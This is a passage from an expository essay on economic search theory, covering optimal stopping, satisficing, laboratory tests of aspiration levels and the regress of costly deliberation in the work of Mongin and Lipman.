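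When all the prizes are the same and each box either contains one or is empty, the rule simplifies further: Pandora should open the boxes in order of their chance of success per dollar. Weitzman notes that this was already a standard way to look for a lost object, and one of the papers he cites for it is by Joseph Kadane and Simon himself.

Weitzman warned that the optimality of his rule "depends more crucially than might be supposed on the simplifying assumptions". For example, if the firm can afford to develop only one process, it should choose alpha. Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box* (2017) lets the searcher take a box without opening it first, which saves the inspection cost but risks a disappointing prize. This option can change both the best order and the best stopping rule.

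### When the distribution is unknown

Stigler noticed that a buyer who enters a completely new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much to search, but he left the problem to others. Rothschild (1974) addressed it in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*. His buyer starts with beliefs about the price distribution, updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing each price, and searches optimally given those beliefs.

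In this setting the best rule may not be a threshold. Suppose the house seller, who still pays $500 per offer, knows that the market is either quiet or busy. In a quiet market, every buyer offers $14,000. In a busy one, half the buyers offer $16,000 and half offer $20,000. If her first offer is $14,000, she learns that the market is quiet and nobody will offer more, so she should accept. If it is $16,000, she learns that the market is busy. Another offer has an even chance of bringing her $4,000 more, which is worth $2,000 on average and costs only $500, so she should refuse. Her best rule is therefore to accept $14,000 and turn down $16,000. No aspiration level describes that rule, because $16,000 meets every aspiration level that $14,000 meets.

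Rothschild showed that a threshold rule is again optimal if the buyer's beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution. Seeing a price then makes that price seem more likely and scales down the probability of every other price by the same factor, so a good offer never gives the buyer reason to expect a much better one next. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules when searchers learn while choosing among options of different kinds.

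Rothschild's buyer also generally becomes less demanding as the search goes on. Someone who keeps finding high prices concludes that high prices are normal and becomes willing to pay them. After some finite number of visits, the buyer will accept any price. Rothschild's result is an optimizing version of Simon's "vague principle" that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find. But the buyer has to calculate much more than Simon had in mind, because each new price changes the beliefs used in every later decision.

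### When the searcher cannot go back

Whether earlier offers stay open makes no difference to McCall's worker, but it matters when the number of offers is limited. If the searcher can go back to earlier offers, the best threshold is the same however many options remain, as Caplin and colleagues proved for a model of this kind. If the searcher can't go back, the threshold has to come down because a refusal near the end is risky. According to Cox and Oaxaca (1992), in *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property*, the main difference between job-search models with and without a deadline is that the reservation wage is constant without one and falls over time with one, as the seller's acceptance price did in the three-week example.

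The secretary problem is the best-known search problem in which the searcher cannot return to a rejected option. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but knows nothing else about their quality, and wants only the best of the whole group, so hiring the second best counts as a failure. Interviews cost nothing, but the employer can see the next candidate only by giving up the current one.

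According to Artinger and colleagues, Gilbert and Mosteller showed in 1966 that the employer should reject the first 37 percent of candidates (exactly 1/e) and then hire the first one who is better than all of those. The 37 percent figure applies to long sequences. With three candidates, the employer should reject the first and hire the next one who is better. This finds the best candidate in three of the six possible orders, while picking at random finds the best a third of the time.

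The best of the rejected candidates sets an aspiration level, which the employer learns from experience rather than derives from a known distribution. An employer who cares only about hiring the best candidate therefore can't do better than to take the first one who meets that level. The 37 percent figure depends on this extreme goal, though. Artinger and colleagues report that Todd and Miller (1999) considered other goals, such as a high average quality of the person hired, and found that they require a shorter search.

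### What the seller has to know

The constant threshold r is the seller's best rule if all of the following are true:

- She knows F, and it stays the same throughout her search.
- Offers are independent, so one offer carries no information about the next.
- She knows c, which is constant and in the same units as the offers.
- She wants the highest net amount on average and doesn't mind risk.
- She can tell what an offer is worth as soon as she gets it.
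- She has no deadline, or she can go back to earlier offers.
- Working out r costs her nothing, in time or effort.

Some of these conditions matter less than others. If the seller dislikes risk, for example, she should still use a threshold, but it may be lower. Cox and Oaxaca note that a risk-averse worker's reservation wage is never above that of a worker who is indifferent to risk.

The existence of F itself needs explaining. McMillan and Rothschild describe an argument by the economist Peter Diamond about shops that sell the same item to identical buyers. Each buyer values the item at $2 and pays to visit each shop. The shop with the lowest price can raise it by slightly less than the cost of a visit without losing customers, since going elsewhere would cost them more than the increase. No price below $2 is stable, so all the shops end up charging $2 and buyers have no reason to search.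 Prices vary in real markets, and economists can account for this by letting shops or buyers differ. But a searcher can't treat F as fixed if sellers set their prices in response to how people search.

Simon objected to the first condition. Once the seller has an acceptance price, she only has to compare each offer with it, but to calculate the best acceptance price, he wrote, she needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers in every later period. He thought a real seller would instead pick a price at which she is sure she could sell by some date, start with a high acceptance price, watch what people offer, and adjust "without ever making probability calculations". Rothschild was building on the optimal theory, but he shared Simon's objection. He called the known distribution "a very poor assumption" and thought it absurd to suppose that consumers know the distributions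 they face or behave as if they did.

A seller who knows roughly what the distribution is doesn't need to be exact, since any acceptance price from $16,500 to $20,000 does nearly as well as the best one. But that range depends on F and c, and a seller who is badly wrong about F can choose a price far outside it. McCall pointed out that overoptimistic workers stay unemployed longer than they expect, and longer than they would if they knew the true distribution.

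The losses can be large. Suppose the seller thinks that offers exceed $10,000 by an average of $6,000, when the true figure is $4,000. She calculates an acceptance price of about $24,900 and expects to sell in 12 weeks. If she never revises her estimate, she will wait about 42 weeks on average and net about $8,100, which is less than the lowest possible offer. If she instead thinks the figure is $2,000, her acceptance price will be about $12,800, and she will sell in two weeks on average and net about $15,800. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a seller who copied a neighbor's acceptance price of $15,000 without calculating anything would net more, $17,300. An overoptimistic seller would probably revise her estimate well before week 42, as the searcher does in a model McCall sketched, but she would then face the harder problem that Rothschild studied.

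### Which thresholds are optimal

Under the conditions listed above, the best way to search is to satisfice with the right aspiration level, but someone who satisfices may not be using that level. If each offer costs $500, a seller who holds out for $18,300 has an aspiration level that can be derived from the search costs, while a neighbour who faces the same offers and settles for $15,000 does not.

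An economist could still assume that waiting costs the neighbour more, and so argue that she is optimizing. In the worked example, $15,000 is the best acceptance price if each week of waiting costs about $1,150. Upkeep and interest come to only $500, but perhaps she dislikes having strangers walk through her house and would pay $650 a week to avoid it. This might be true, and McCall and Weitzman both rightly count the psychological cost of searching as a real cost. But in this example every acceptance price above $10,000 is optimal for some weekly cost, so an economist who infers the cost from the threshold will find that every such seller is optimizing. Unless the economist has another way to find out what waiting costs her, the claim that her threshold is optimal can't be wrong, and so we learn nothing about her from it.

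## Whether people's stopping rules are the optimal ones

Experimenters can test whether a stopping rule is optimal more easily than an economist who sees only a seller's threshold, because they set the distribution of offers and often the cost of each search. They can tell people the distribution, change one condition at a time, and see whether people's aspiration levels move as an optimal searcher's would. Changing the conditions is useful because a rule of thumb may match the optimal policy in one setting but is unlikely to keep matching it in others.

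### Hunting for the largest sum

Caplin and colleagues, who paid people to mark their current favourite while still deciding, gave New York University undergraduates lists of dollar amounts written as arithmetic problems. An option worth $8 might read "nine minus four plus two plus one". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option required either three or seven additions and subtractions. The instructions included a graph of the distribution of amounts. In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and each student received the value of two of their choices, picked at random.

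In a second version, 76 students had up to two minutes per list and could change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment in the two minutes and paid the student whatever option they had selected then. Since nobody knew the moment in advance, it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected. The record of switches therefore shows how each student's opinion changed during the search.

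| Options | Operations per option | Missed the best option, standard version | Missed the best option, switches recorded | Estimated aspiration level, switches recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Students missed the best option more often when the list was longer or the sums were harder. In the standard version, the average loss per list ranged from 41 cents for ten simple options to $7.12 for forty complex ones.

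The switches largely fit Simon's model. People who work out one sum at a time and keep the best should switch only to a more valuable option, and the students switched to a less valuable one in just 10 percent of rounds. They also tended to keep searching while they held less than a certain amount and to stop once they held more. The last column of the table gives the amounts that best separate stopping from continuing, for the 68 students whose switches clearly fit one-at-a-time search. Depending on the treatment, these amounts account for 78 to 90 percent of the decisions to stop or go on, compared with 50 percent if people stopped at random. A time budget fits much less well, because students who found a high amount early stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took longest.

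Some students no doubt made arithmetic mistakes, but most of the options they missed seem to be ones they never worked out. Caplin and colleagues tested whether errors alone could explain the choices by fitting a model in which people examine the whole list but see each value with a random error. To fit the final choices for lists of forty simple options, the errors needed a standard deviation of about $3.50, when the average option was worth only $4. Even with such large errors, the model predicted that students would miss the best option in 44 percent of the hardest lists, while they missed it in 81 percent. People who made errors that large would also switch to worse options much more often than the students did.

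### How the aspiration levels moved

So the students satisficed, in the sense that they stopped at a good-enough option. To find out whether their thresholds were optimal, Caplin and colleagues worked out what an optimal searcher would do in the same experiment.

Examining an option takes more effort when the sums are harder, so the threshold should be lower for complex options than for simple ones, and it was at every list length. The threshold should not depend on list length, since students could always go back to an earlier option. But the students' thresholds rose steadily with length, from $9.54 to $15.54 for simple options and from $6.36 to $10.84 for complex ones.

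Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were following a habit from outside the laboratory, where people seldom know the distribution of the options and a longer list gives them a reason to search more before settling. The habit doesn't help when the experimenter has already shown them the distribution.

Some of the rise may come from the estimation method, which assumes that everyone in a treatment has the same threshold, to within about a dollar. If people differ by more than that, the estimate depends partly on the values they were holding when they decided, which tend to be higher in longer lists. This is unlikely to account for a rise of six dollars, but the exact figures may be off.

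Caplin and colleagues used the version with recorded switches to test whether students lowered their thresholds over time. An optimal searcher would accept less and less as the two minutes passed, because the computer's random moment is increasingly likely to have gone by, in which case further search earns nothing. The test compared the amounts at which each student stopped with those at which the same student carried on. If the threshold is fixed, every amount that led to stopping should be higher than every amount that led to carrying on. If the threshold declines, this has to hold only when the decision to carry on came later in the two minutes than the decision to stop. The students violated 24 percent of the comparisons implied by a fixed threshold and 32 percent of those implied by a declining one. If they had been lowering their thresholds, they should have violated a smaller share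 of the second set.

There is weak evidence that the students responded to this incentive in a cruder way. Their thresholds should be lower overall in the version with recorded switches than in the standard version. They were lower in four of the six treatments, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. A student could lower their threshold just by noticing that long searches don't pay well, without adjusting it from second to second.

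### Aspirations that fall while people wait

Students in a different experiment did lower their thresholds, although an optimal searcher in their position would have kept them constant. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, had undergraduates wait at a screen for job offers, which arrived at random moments while a search cost built up. Before seeing each offer, the student typed the lowest amount they would take, and the computer accepted the offer if it was higher. Students had no reason to misstate their minimum, since doing so could only make them lose an offer they wanted or accept one they didn't.

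The best minimum was the same throughout a search, for the same reason the house seller's best threshold is constant. On the first offer of the experiment, students' minimums averaged 102 percent of the optimum. But in searches that lasted at least two offers, the minimum fell by an average of 4.16 experimental dollars between the first offer and the one the student accepted. The optimum averaged 13.42. Fu, Sefton and Upward found declining minimums in a later laboratory task as well (*Social comparisons in job search*, 2017).

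Learning about the market does not seem to explain why the students' minimums fell during a search, though it can rationally make a searcher less demanding, as it does Rothschild's buyer. Each student had first watched a two-minute demonstration of offers arriving and seen a chart of their distribution. The stronger evidence is that when students began a new search under the same conditions, their minimums went back up by about as much as they had fallen. If they had learned that offers were poor, they would have started the new search with lower expectations.

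To find out whether money or time was responsible, Brown and colleagues ran one treatment with a search cost but no waiting and another with waiting but no search cost. Waiting alone made the students' aspiration levels fall about as steeply as waiting and costs together, while costs alone made them fall less than half as steeply. Either way, the students behaved more like Simon's seller, who lowers her price after a bad month, than like McCall's worker.

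### Looking one step ahead

When every option in an experiment comes from the same distribution, people who plan the whole search use the same threshold as people who plan only one step ahead, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Using Weitzman's boxes makes it possible to tell them apart, because the two groups may open the boxes in different orders.

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, used this fact to test 129 subjects at Harvard. In one of their games, a subject had a guaranteed $1 and two uncertain projects. The long shot was worth $21 with probability 0.09, the safer project was worth $10 with probability 0.76, and both were otherwise worth nothing. It cost $1 to find out whether a project had succeeded. Under Weitzman's rule, the reservation values are about $9.89 for the long shot and $8.68 for the safer project, so the subject should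 investigate the long shot first. A person who treats each investigation as the last expects to gain 80 cents from the long shot and $5.84 from the safer project, and so starts with the safer one.

Across five games of this type, 34 percent of first moves followed the optimal rule and 63 percent followed the one-step rule. In five other games, where the two rules agreed, 74 percent of first moves followed them. The subjects were evidently sensitive to costs and benefits but didn't look far enough ahead.

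People who planned only one step ahead also lost very little money. In the game above, the best plan earns $7.11 on average and the one-step plan earns $7.03. The experiment is good evidence of how people search, but much weaker evidence that they would search this way if it cost them a lot. One-step searchers are not satisficing in the narrow sense either, since they pick the best next step. Their method is closer to Simon's broader sense, in which solving a simplified problem exactly counts as satisficing.

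The second experiment by Gabaix and colleagues came closer to testing good-enough stopping itself. Subjects chose among eight goods with ten attributes each. They could see the value of each good's first attribute but had to click on a box to see any other. In one part of the experiment, each of the 388 subjects had 25 minutes to play as many of these games as they liked, so spending longer on one game left less time for others. Nobody can compute the fully optimal policy for this problem, so the researchers compared the one-step model with several models in which people stop searching as soon as a good reaches a fixed aspiration level.

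The number of boxes the satisficing models opened in each game had almost no correlation with the number people opened (between −0.005 and 0.026), while the one-step model's correlation was 0.66. Satisficers should stop because they have found something good. This had some effect on when the subjects stopped, but the expected benefit of looking further had a much stronger effect. The subjects also became more likely to stop as they opened more boxes, which neither kind of model predicts.

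This is the strongest laboratory evidence against satisficing, but the version tested was rather rigid. Each satisficing model used a single aspiration level for all subjects and games, whereas Simon's agent raises and lowers hers. Gabaix and colleagues found slight signs of such adjustment, as subjects who had just earned more searched slightly longer in the next game.

Two eye-tracking experiments gave more support to Simon. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, recorded what shoppers looked at as they chose among packets of noodles. In their model, a product is satisfactory if all its attributes are acceptable, and a strength in one attribute can't make up for a weakness in another. The data strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule. The model also did better than a standard one, in which consumers weigh up all the attributes of all the products,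 at predicting choices it had not been fitted to. But the standard model doesn't include search, so the result doesn't show whether the shoppers stopped at the optimal point. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, gave people three seconds to choose among 4, 9 or 16 snacks. People were good at picking the best of the snacks they had looked at, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

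### When people adjust in the right direction

The best recent evidence for optimal search comes from a much larger experiment. In *Space Exploration*, Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) had 2,497 people search online for a prize among 100 positions in a row. Each position held between 0 and 100 cents, and uncovering one cost a fixed amount. One group knew only that neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents. Another group also knew that at least one position held 100 cents.

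For people in the second group, each low prize narrows down where the dollar could be. If a position holds 30 cents, the dollar must be at least seven positions away. An optimal searcher would therefore become more demanding as the search went on, whereas a searcher following Simon's rule that aspirations fall after disappointments would become less demanding.

The participants became more demanding, and with the same best prize in hand, they were less likely to stop than people in the first group, especially when that prize was between 50 and 80 cents. Across the groups who knew something about how prizes were related, 96 percent of searches were in places where a better prize was still possible, and more than half the participants never searched anywhere else.

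Selection could explain part of the rising threshold. People who are hard to please keep searching longest, so the average threshold among those still searching can rise even if nobody's own threshold does. The researchers uncovered some positions at random before these tasks began, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The comparison between the two groups is more convincing because participants were randomly assigned to them.

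The experiment also tested only whether behaviour changed in the right direction. Malladi and colleagues explain that the full optimal policy for their problem is intractable, so nobody knows what the best thresholds were. People can respond sensibly to what they know about the prizes and still stop too early or too late. Subjects in Gabaix and colleagues' 25-minute games would have earned more by searching less, while subjects in earlier experiments often searched too little. Bigoni, Boldrini and colleagues found both errors in one experiment, reported in *An Experiment on Social Search*.

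Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, found that the optimal model predicts well even where it describes the search wrongly. They asked online workers to look for a low price in up to 100 shops, and made them type in a 16-digit code to see each price. Many people went back to an earlier shop before they had tried them all, which someone with a constant search cost and a constant threshold would never do. In several treatments, people's willingness to go on searching also depended on the prices they had seen, which rules out Stigler's buyer, who fixes the number of visits in advance. Yet the constant-threshold model and Stigler's model, once fitted, predicted the number of searches and the prices paid about equally well.

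For Friedman's purposes that is a success, but we learn little from it about how people decide when to stop. Evidence from real purchases is no clearer. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, reports that people buying books online didn't always buy from the last shop they looked at, and that the prices they saw had no effect on whether they kept looking. Both findings fit a rule of visiting a fixed number of shops better than they fit satisficing, though Dean warns that the data can't distinguish very clearly between the two.

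### Costs that nobody measured

A defender of optimal search can reply that these experimenters left out factors that affect when students stop searching. Students may find arithmetic unpleasant, get tired, or not quite believe what the instructions tell them about the distribution. If we counted these factors, their stopping rules might turn out to be optimal.

Some versions of this reply make predictions, several of which are wrong. If students were still learning or were tiring over the session, their performance should have differed between early and late rounds. Caplin and colleagues reversed the order of the rounds for half the students and found no effect. If students tired while working through a long list, they should also have settled for less on long lists, but they held out for more.

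A dislike of arithmetic can explain why students stopped early, but not why their thresholds rose with the length of the list. In the standard version of the experiment, the estimated threshold for simple options was $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. By the reservation-value equation, both thresholds are optimal only if working out one simple sum costs a student about 32 cents on the short list and about 6 cents on the long one, even though the sums were equally hard on both.

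The decline in minimums that Brown and colleagues observed is easier to reconcile with optimal search. They show that if waiting becomes more and more unpleasant, a searcher who takes this into account should accept less and less. This explanation fits their finding that waiting mattered more than money. It also fits the recovery between searches, provided that the unpleasantness starts afresh each time. It fits less well with the treatment in which nobody had to wait, where minimums still fell by 1.83 experimental dollars on average. The only thing building up in that treatment was money the students had already spent, which an optimal searcher ignores.

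Experimenters can also try to measure the missing cost separately. Düll and colleagues ran extra treatments to estimate how much the cost of each search rises as people search more. Others have added a specific motive to the model and tested the resulting predictions. Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025), in *Choosing to search*, proposed that people judge what they find against a default option, so having a default makes them hold out for more, and their experiments supported this. Miura, Inukai and Sasaki (2019), in *Testing the Reference-Dependent Model*, tested a similar idea without assuming any particular point of comparison, and their participants' searches did not fit it. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, found that plain optimal search accounted for the differences between their treatments, and adding regret, risk aversion or attention to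 sunk costs did not improve the model.

Researchers can test whether people behave optimally even without knowing how burdensome those people find it to gather and process information. Caplin and Dean developed such a test in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, and in simple cases their subjects adjusted their attention to the incentives as an optimizer would. Suppose two quizzes are equally hard, but one pays $1 for a right answer and the other pays $10. Someone who studies hard for the $1 quiz and barely looks at the $10 one can't be optimizing, however much she dislikes studying, because she could swap the two efforts and earn more for the same total amount of studying.

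The argument depends on studying being equally unpleasant for both quizzes. If we assume she dislikes studying more whenever $10 is at stake, her choices are optimal again, but a similar assumption would make anyone's choices optimal. The same goes for the students and their sums. An economist may have independent evidence that a sum is five times as burdensome to work out on a short list, such as how much students would pay to skip one. Without such evidence, the reply is no more testable than the guess that the house seller's neighbour settled for $15,000 because she dislikes having strangers in her house.

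## Costly thinking and the regress of deciding how to decide

The reservation value is the seller's best acceptance price only if working it out costs her nothing. Suppose she knows too little about the market to calculate it, and a consultant will do it for $1,500. In the earlier example, the best acceptance price netted her $18,300 on average, and copying the neighbour's price of $15,000 netted her $17,300. Hiring the consultant would leave her with an average of $16,800, so she does better to copy the neighbour. If the consultant charged $500, she would do better to pay.

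An economist can therefore extend the cost-based derivation from search to thinking. A seller who settles for a rough figure may be doing as well as she can, given what a better figure would cost her. But she can't tell whether the consultant is worth hiring unless she knows that the best price would bring her about $1,000 more, and she needs the consultant's calculation to know that. Even if there is a best amount of thinking for her to do, she may have no way to find out what it is.

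### What a calculation is worth

Computer scientists have studied this problem because a program with limited time has to decide which calculations to bother with. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the computation's cost. Write u(a) for the agent's current estimate of how good action a is, and u<sub>c</sub>(a) for the estimate after computation c. Then

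value of c = E[max<sub>a</sub> u<sub>c</sub>(a)] − max<sub>a</sub> u(a) − cost of c

Suppose the seller has a cash offer of $17,000 and another offer that would pay her in instalments over ten years. She thinks the instalments are equally likely to be worth $14,000 or $19,000 in today's money, which averages $16,500, so without calculating further she would take the cash. If she works out the exact figure, there is a 50% chance she will find that the instalments are worth $19,000 and gain $2,000 by switching. The calculation is therefore worth $1,000 before costs, or $700 if an accountant charges $300 for it. If she were sure that the instalments were worth between $12,000 and $16,000, the calculation couldn't change her decision, so she shouldn't pay for it.

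The expected gain here has the same form as the one in the equation for the reservation value. Both are the average amount by which a new figure might exceed the current one. Thinking harder about an offer you already have is much like searching for another. The students in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues did both at once whenever they worked out a sum.

Two computations can be worth more together than separately. Suppose the instalment offer is worth $15,000 on average, but its exact value depends on future interest rates and the buyer's credit record. Each is equally likely to add or subtract $1,500, and the seller can look into either for $100. Good news about one raises the offer's expected value to only $16,500, which is still less than the cash, so neither enquiry alone can change her decision. Good news about both raises it to $18,000, which happens a quarter of the time, so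 the pair is worth $250 before costs. If she makes the second enquiry only after good news from the first, she spends $150 on average and comes out $100 ahead. Someone who values computations one at a time would make neither enquiry, and most of Gabaix and colleagues' subjects seemed to value their investigations this way.

To avoid this mistake, the seller would have to compare whole sequences of computations, which is usually harder than her original problem. According to *Metareasoning for planning under uncertainty*, researchers who write programs that reason about their own planning have avoided the general problem by simplifying or approximating it.

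### The best strategy a limited mind can run

Psychologists have applied the same trade-off to whole strategies. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a particular brain as the one that maximizes

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used]

among all the strategies that the brain can carry out. A researcher first describes the problem that people are solving, then makes assumptions about which mental operations they can use and what each one costs. The researcher next works out which strategy built from those operations makes the best trade-off, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

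This kind of analysis can make some very hasty strategies look sensible. In one experiment, people predicted how long a cake would take to bake, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether deciding from so few examples could be optimal.

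In the simplest case, a person chooses between two options, one of which is right. Someone who could take everything they know into account would always choose the likelier option, which is right with probability p. A sampler instead imagines a few possible outcomes, drawn in proportion to their probabilities, and chooses the option that is right in most of them. With one sample and a p of 0.7, the sampler chooses the likelier option 70 percent of the time and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

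Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Guessing is then right 50 percent of the time, and a perfectly informed choice is right 75 percent of the time. A single sample raises the person's accuracy from 50 to 67 percent, two thirds of the possible improvement. Now suppose the person has 100 seconds, needs one second to carry out each choice, and earns $1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The table shows average earnings by how long each sample takes.

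| Samples per choice | Right answers | Earnings if a sample takes 1 second | Earnings if a sample takes 0.1 seconds | Earnings if a sample takes 0.01 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 | 67% | $33 | $61 | $66 |
| 3 | 70% | $18 | $54 | $68 |
| 25 | 74% | $3 | $21 | $59 |

If a sample takes a second, the person should just guess, because even if one sample guaranteed the right answer, taking it would halve the number of choices, and the person would earn no more than $50. If a sample takes a tenth of a second, one is best. Penalties for wrong answers make thinking more worthwhile, but Vul and colleagues found that even when a wrong answer loses $1, one sample is best as long as carrying out a choice takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. More flexible rules, such as drawing samples until enough of them agree, needed about as few samples.

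These results assume that the decision-maker always has another choice of the same kind to make. The seller has only one house, so she can't use an hour saved by guessing at a price to sell a second one. She should think for longer than someone who faces a hundred small choices in a row.

Vul and colleagues predicted that people would draw more samples when more was at stake. In 25 earlier experiments where people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes, they found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples per bet (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). But they had to infer the number of samples from how often people bet on the more likely outcome. The correlation therefore shows that people bet on that outcome more consistently when they have more to gain, which could be true whether or not they decide by sampling.

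Acting on one sample isn't satisficing in the narrow sense, because it involves no aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths' example of satisficing is a person who wants to win at least $5 and takes the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest. They treat this as the solution to an optimal stopping problem, and cite Caplin and colleagues' proof that satisficing can be optimal when information is costly. The students in Caplin and colleagues' study didn't keep to the optimal aspiration level, so the proof explains at most why they used a threshold.

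Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most of our decisions, so people use those strategies without solving the optimization problem themselves. They contrast this with Stigler's approach, in which a buyer has to work out how many shops to visit. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the strategies to be perfect, because learning is also limited, and people may need rules of thumb for choosing among their rules of thumb.

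They also say it is too early to know how close people come to the optimum. In one task they review, people judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, and earn more for getting more judgments right in the time available. People gather more evidence than they should before answering, so they think too much. A researcher could respond by revising the assumed costs until the extra evidence looked worthwhile, as an economist could for the house seller's neighbour. Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to stop revising and accept that people fall short, after a reasonable attempt to model the constraints accurately.

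### Why the costs keep adding up

In resource-rational analysis, the researcher looks for the best strategy, and the search takes none of the time or effort of the person being studied. If that person had to find the strategy herself, the search would take time and effort, and so would finding the best way to search.

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, gives a notation for this regress. Let P be the original problem, and let F add the cost of solving a problem to that problem. For the seller, P is which acceptance price to set, F(P) is how much effort to put into finding that price, and F(F(P)) is how much effort to put into solving F(P). Each problem leaves out the cost of solving it, and including that cost produces the next problem.

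Savage, whose axioms Bordley and LiCalzi used, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act one must decide on would lead to an endless regress. He later gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected utility theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In a 1975 discussion of bounded rationality, the economist Sidney Winter wrote that an optimization that takes its own costs into account might run into "the logical difficulties of self-reference".

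A regress isn't always a problem. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always depend on prior planning, because the planning would also have to be intelligent and so would need planning of its own. Mongin replies that an infinite series can be harmless if the answer eventually stops changing. If the seller's best decision at some level is also the best at every later level, she loses nothing by stopping there.

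#### Mongin's firm

Mongin builds a model in which it does keep changing, adapted from earlier work with Bernard Walliser. A firm decides how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage it has to pay. It employs programmers to work this out, and pays them the same wage. Suppose the wage can be low or high, and the firm can make 100 units or 60, with these profits before it pays the programmers:

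| | Make 100 units | Make 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage | $1,000 | $900 |
| High wage | $500 | $600 |

Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to carry out if it can lead to more decisions. For example, a rule with two possible decisions might cost $20, and a rule with one might cost $5.

1. At the first level, the firm ignores the cost of programming. Its best rule is to make 100 units if the wage is low and 60 if it is high.
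2. At the second level, the firm counts the cost of first-level rules. If the wage is low, the rule "always make 100" leads to the same output as the two-answer rule and costs $15 less. If the wage is high, "always make 60" is cheaper in the same way. The best second-level rule is therefore to use "always make 100" when the wage is low and "always make 60" when it is high.
3. That second-level rule has two possible answers itself, and the firm hasn't yet counted what it costs to carry out. At the third level it does. If the wage is low, it is cheaper to have a second-level rule that always selects "always make 100", and if the wage is high, one that always selects "always make 60". The best third-level rule has to choose between these two, so it has two answers as well.

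The same thing happens at every later level. Each program includes the cost of the one below it but not its own, so the next level always replaces it with something cheaper. The only exception is when the best first-level rule is constant. If making 100 units were best at both wages, the firm would use "always make 100" from the start and have no reason to change at any later level.

The regress in this example changes only the firm's procedure. At every level, the firm still makes 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. Mongin mentions that one could judge whether a regress settles by its first-level decisions, but thinks this less plausible than judging by the rules. Judged by first-level decisions, this regress would be harmless. The apparent savings are also suspicious, because at each level the firm sees the wage and picks a rule to suit it before the cost of doing so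 has been counted. Mongin acknowledges that the result depends on the same wage affecting costs at every level, and that the regress could behave very differently otherwise.

A defender of optimization might say that the later levels don't matter because real people think through only a few. Mongin replies that people who optimize only up to some level aren't really optimizing. If they are optimizing at the later levels without knowing it, the economist who says so has to specify the costs at those levels, and so faces the regress instead of them.

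Another defence of optimization is that every decision rule leads to a regress, so optimization is no worse off than its rivals. Mongin replies that some rules easily become stable. A firm could optimize up to the second level and then keep the rule it already has at every later level. This might be quite inefficient, but it is stable, and Mongin counts it as bounded rationality rather than optimization. Mongin does not claim to have proved that optimizing is impossible, and says the argument works only if those who think optimizing is always rational bear the burden of proof.

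### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that such a regress can end. In Lipman's example, a person chooses between $100 for certain and a payoff that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in principle she has everything she needs to work out which option is better. In practice she doesn't know, and Lipman treats her as uncertain about whether the number is prime, just as she might be uncertain about the weather.

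What she should do depends on how likely she thinks the number is to be prime. If she thinks it is as likely to be prime as not, the uncertain payoff is worth $100 on average, and finding out is worth up to $50. But if she knows that only about one in 1,150 numbers of this length is prime, and believes that someone picked this one at random, she should take the uncertain payoff straight away, because testing the number would be worth only about 9 cents.

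Lipman starts with the two payoffs and adds every procedure the agent could use to choose between them, such as testing the number on a computer. She may not know how long the test will take or whether her computer can do it, so Lipman models that uncertainty too. She could reduce it by, for example, buying a book of algorithms, but she may not know how useful the book will be. Each round adds new options and new uncertainty about them.

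Adding a level for every whole number is generally not enough to finish the list. At each level, she can investigate only the levels below it. A plan that uses one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end doesn't belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones that includes such plans, and continues adding levels from there. Mathematicians call such a sequence transfinite.

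Lipman proves that if there is some limit to how much a single computation can reveal, the sequence eventually reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing new to the decision maker's list of options. The list then includes every way she has of learning more about the options on it. Lipman argues that we then have to assume she takes the option that looks best to her, since thinking further is already one of the options.

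Lipman's result is compatible with Mongin's because Mongin asks whether the best rule stays the same as the firm counts more of its costs, while Lipman asks whether the list of options and uncertainties stops growing.

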